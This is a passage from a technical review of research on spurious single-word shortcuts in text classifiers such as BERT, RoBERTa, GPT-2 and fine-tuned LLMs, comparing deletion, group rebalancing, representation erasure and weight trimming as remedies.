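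The remaining pattern, a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second, had the highest odds ratio, about 10. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this pattern is weak evidence for it. Removing the pattern lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points, almost as much as the 7.9 points for negation. The test had only 27 edited pairs, and Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that it had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size.

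A deletion list could not deal with most of these patterns, because overlap depends on which words two sentences share, and length doesn't depend on which words appear.

### Why the sentiment patterns had no effect

The same procedure gave a very different result for film reviews. All ten patterns for IMDB and all ten for SST2 were lists of sentiment words, such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful". The first three stages therefore did not separate genuine words from spurious ones, even though GPT-4o had been told to leave out patterns that the task requires. Eight of the IMDB patterns and five of the SST2 patterns occurred often enough to test, and BERT used none of them by the standard above. Removing them changed its probabilities by an average of 0.67 points on IMDB and 0.26 on SST2.

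This doesn't contradict Wang and Culotta's 2020 deletion results, which concerned names and other supposedly spurious words, whereas the patterns here are genuine. A director's name would be unlikely to reach the top ten, because patterns that cover many texts rank higher and each name appears in only a few.

The document classifiers also differ in how much they depend on particular words. A bag-of-words model has a separate coefficient for "superb", so replacing the word with other praise changes the score by the difference in coefficients. BERT has learned that many expressions mean roughly the same thing. GPT-4o's edits had to keep a positive review positive, so they presumably left or added other praise, and BERT still detected the sentiment without the replaced words.

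The result for toxic comments confirms that the editing test can't separate genuine words from spurious ones. On Civil Comments, BERT and RoBERTa used all ten patterns that the filter selected. Removing one of them, a list of insults including "idiot" and "stupid", had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of toxicity by 67 points. "Idiot" is as genuine a sign of toxicity as "superb" is of praise, yet only one of them passed the test. The test measures how much the classifier depends on a word when the rest of the text still supports the same label.

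Six of the other patterns contained names of religious, racial or sexual groups, and removing them lowered the probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 points. These estimates are probably too high, because GPT-4o removed all the patterns in a comment at once. If a comment contained both "muslim" and "idiot", the effect of deleting the insult was also attributed to the group name. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten patterns still had a significant effect on BERT.

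### Rebalancing groups instead of deleting words

*UNMASK* uses the words it finds to retrain the classifier's last layer, rather than deleting them. This method, called deep feature reweighting, leaves BERT's earlier layers unchanged and refits only the final logistic regression on their outputs.

Each rule divides the comments into four groups, toxic or harmless and with or without the pattern, and the training data for this step include the same number from each. Within this sample, the pattern by itself no longer predicts the label. The new last layer is therefore less likely to rely on it but can still use it in combination with other information.

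Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among 16 groups, which are the toxic and harmless comments about each of eight social groups. Earlier work reached 70.1% on this measure but needed people to label the social groups mentioned in each comment. The rules reached about the same accuracy without those labels. The table compares several ways of choosing the patterns for BERT, each followed by the same retraining.

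| Patterns used for balancing | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 58.97 | 92.59 |
| Ten words most correlated with a label | 64.80 | 90.44 |
| Correlated words that passed the statistical filter | 68.19 | 90.51 |
| Language model's proposals, unfiltered | 65.10 | 89.71 |
| Nine patterns from the full procedure | 71.84 | 90.99 |

The full procedure raised worst-group accuracy by almost 13 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1.6.

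The ten words with the highest pointwise mutual information with a label were all insults. Deleting them would do little for fairness and would probably do a lot of harm. Harmless comments that quote or discuss an insult would benefit, but a classifier would miss many comments whose only sign of toxicity is the word "idiot". It would still have "gay" and "muslim" in its vocabulary, and it might rely on them more.

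Yet balancing the groups with the same ten insults raised worst-group accuracy by six points. Mistakenly flagging a genuine word does less harm when the list is used for balancing than for deletion, because the classifier can still use the word.

Some of the gain may come from balancing the labels rather than from the patterns. Standard BERT did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians. Toxic comments are rare in Civil Comments but make up half of each balanced sample, so retraining makes the classifier more likely to label any comment toxic. That alone would raise accuracy on the worst group and lower it on the much more numerous harmless comments. Retraining on samples balanced only by label would show how much of the gain comes from this shift.

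Product of experts is another way to use the same patterns. A small model learns to predict the label from the patterns alone, and BERT learns what that model can't predict from them. With the patterns from the full procedure, BERT was more accurate on harmless comments about all eight groups than with the three simpler lists, by up to 6.1 points, but less accurate on toxic comments about all eight, by up to 5.9 points. Average group accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 77.7% after standard training, while worst-group accuracy rose by seven points.

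On language inference, last-layer retraining lowered BERT's overall accuracy by 3.4 points and its worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9%, with groups defined here by label and negation. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that retraining only the last layer can't correct patterns as complicated as word overlap. Retraining the whole model on the balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy to 68.6%, which fits this explanation.

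In Park and colleagues' simplified model, worst-group error depends on how closely the last layer's weights follow differences between groups with the same label, compared with differences between labels. Changing the last layer helps only if the earlier layers already represent the differences between labels well.

### Erasing patterns from the representation

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried erasing the patterns from BERT's internal representation with a method called LEACE. It makes the smallest change to the representation that prevents any linear classifier from detecting the pattern. LEACE does this in a single calculation, whereas Joshi and colleagues used repeated projections.

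Erasure lowered BERT's accuracy on language inference by about 15 points, because word overlap is real evidence of entailment and erasure removed some of that useful information. The effect is visible on HANS, the test set of sentence pairs with high word overlap. Standard BERT labelled almost every pair an entailment. It was right on more than 97% of the entailments but on only 9.5% of the non-entailments in the part of HANS that tests word overlap most directly. After erasure, accuracy on those non-entailments rose to 50.2%, and accuracy on the entailments fell to 72.2%.

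The damage was even greater for sentiment. Erasing the eight patterns that BERT didn't use, according to the editing test, lowered accuracy on IMDB from 92.1% to 72.2%. Retraining the last layer with the same eight patterns lowered it by only 0.2 points. The patterns were lists of praise and criticism, so the direction that distinguishes texts with "superb" from texts without it is probably close to the direction that distinguishes good reviews from bad ones. Unlike editing, which removes only the words themselves, erasure also removes what they have in common with all the other praise.

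### Single-word shortcuts in generative language models

BERT and RoBERTa are small by current standards and are mainly used to classify or represent texts. Researchers have since studied single-word shortcuts in models built to generate text. The strongest experiments plant a shortcut in the training data, so the researchers know which word is spurious.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, did this with actors' names in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They put one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another's into some negative ones, then fine-tuned the model to classify two-sentence extracts. Only 72 of the 24,862 training reviews (0.3%) contained a planted name. At test time, they gave each review three different names:

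| Review | Name that fits the label | Original name | Name that contradicts the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.78 | 84.09 | 54.30 |
| Negative | 87.41 | 69.91 | 33.43 |

The outer columns show accuracy on the majority and minority groups, and the middle column shows roughly what accuracy would be if the planted name were replaced with an ordinary one. On average, replacement would lower majority accuracy by 15 points and raise minority accuracy by 33, so it would improve overall accuracy only if the minority share were above about 31%. The minority share for "spielberg" in SST2 is 8%, so replacing that name would lower overall accuracy.

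When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every review whose name contradicted the label. Even when names appeared in only 0.1% of the reviews and matched the expected label 80% of the time, accuracy on the minority subgroup dropped by four points.

Eshuijs and colleagues traced the shortcut to a few attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. These heads used the actor's name to push the prediction towards a label. Switching them off had much the same effect as removing the name. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 72% when the name contradicted the label, fell from 93% to 82% when it matched, and stayed at about 78% with the original names. Words can also be flagged with a score based on how much each one contributes through these heads. The score separated planted names from random ones well and also flagged the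 rating "4/10" in ordinary reviews.

Fine-tuning on data with a perfect shortcut can make a model worse at a task it could already do. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) added a marker to the start of every negative IMDB review and fine-tuned recent models with up to seven billion parameters. Accuracy on a test set with equal numbers from each group fell from about 87% to about 51% for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The reviews still contained all their sentiment words, but the marker made those words unnecessary; Sun and Troitskii describe it as the only signal available in training. Deleting the marker before training should prevent the failure and do no harm, because it carries no information about the review itself.

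For natural shortcuts, including identity terms in Civil Comments, Sun and Troitskii propose trimming the changes that fine-tuning made to the model's weights. They split each change into components, ordered by size, and keep only the largest 5% to 20%. Across three models and four datasets, this shrank the accuracy gap between majority and minority subgroups by 23% to 68%, while accuracy fell by less than two points. They describe a fivefold reduction in the abstract, but 68% is only about threefold. The trimming itself needs no group labels, but they used the gap between groups to choose how much to trim, which does require labels.

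Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, studied LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They inserted a single date into every training text of one class. When all 25,000 test texts also contained a date, the model assigned 99% of them to that class. When they inserted the date into the other class's training texts instead, the model assigned 98% of the test texts to that other class.

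Larger models are not clearly better at resisting shortcuts. In a harsher version of the experiment, dates made up a tenth of the words in half of one class's reviews. Mateos Salles and colleagues measured how much more accurate each model was on similarly altered test reviews than on clean ones. With the smallest LoRA matrices, the difference was 20 percentage points for a model with 22 million parameters, less than one point for Llama-3-8B (eight billion), and 12 points for a Mistral model with 24 billion. A model that is already 96% accurate on clean reviews can gain at most four points from a shortcut, so a small difference doesn't prove that a model resists it.

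They also tested whether a language model could clean the texts by paraphrasing them, which would make a list of spurious words unnecessary. Planted words changed the prediction 50.1% of the time without paraphrasing and 18.8% of the time with it. Paraphrasing removed stray markup and exclamations but often kept names and numbers, which a faithful paraphrase has to preserve. When the planted words were "Einstein" and "Tokyo", they survived about 76% of the time and changed the prediction 83% of the time, so "Spielberg" would probably survive too.
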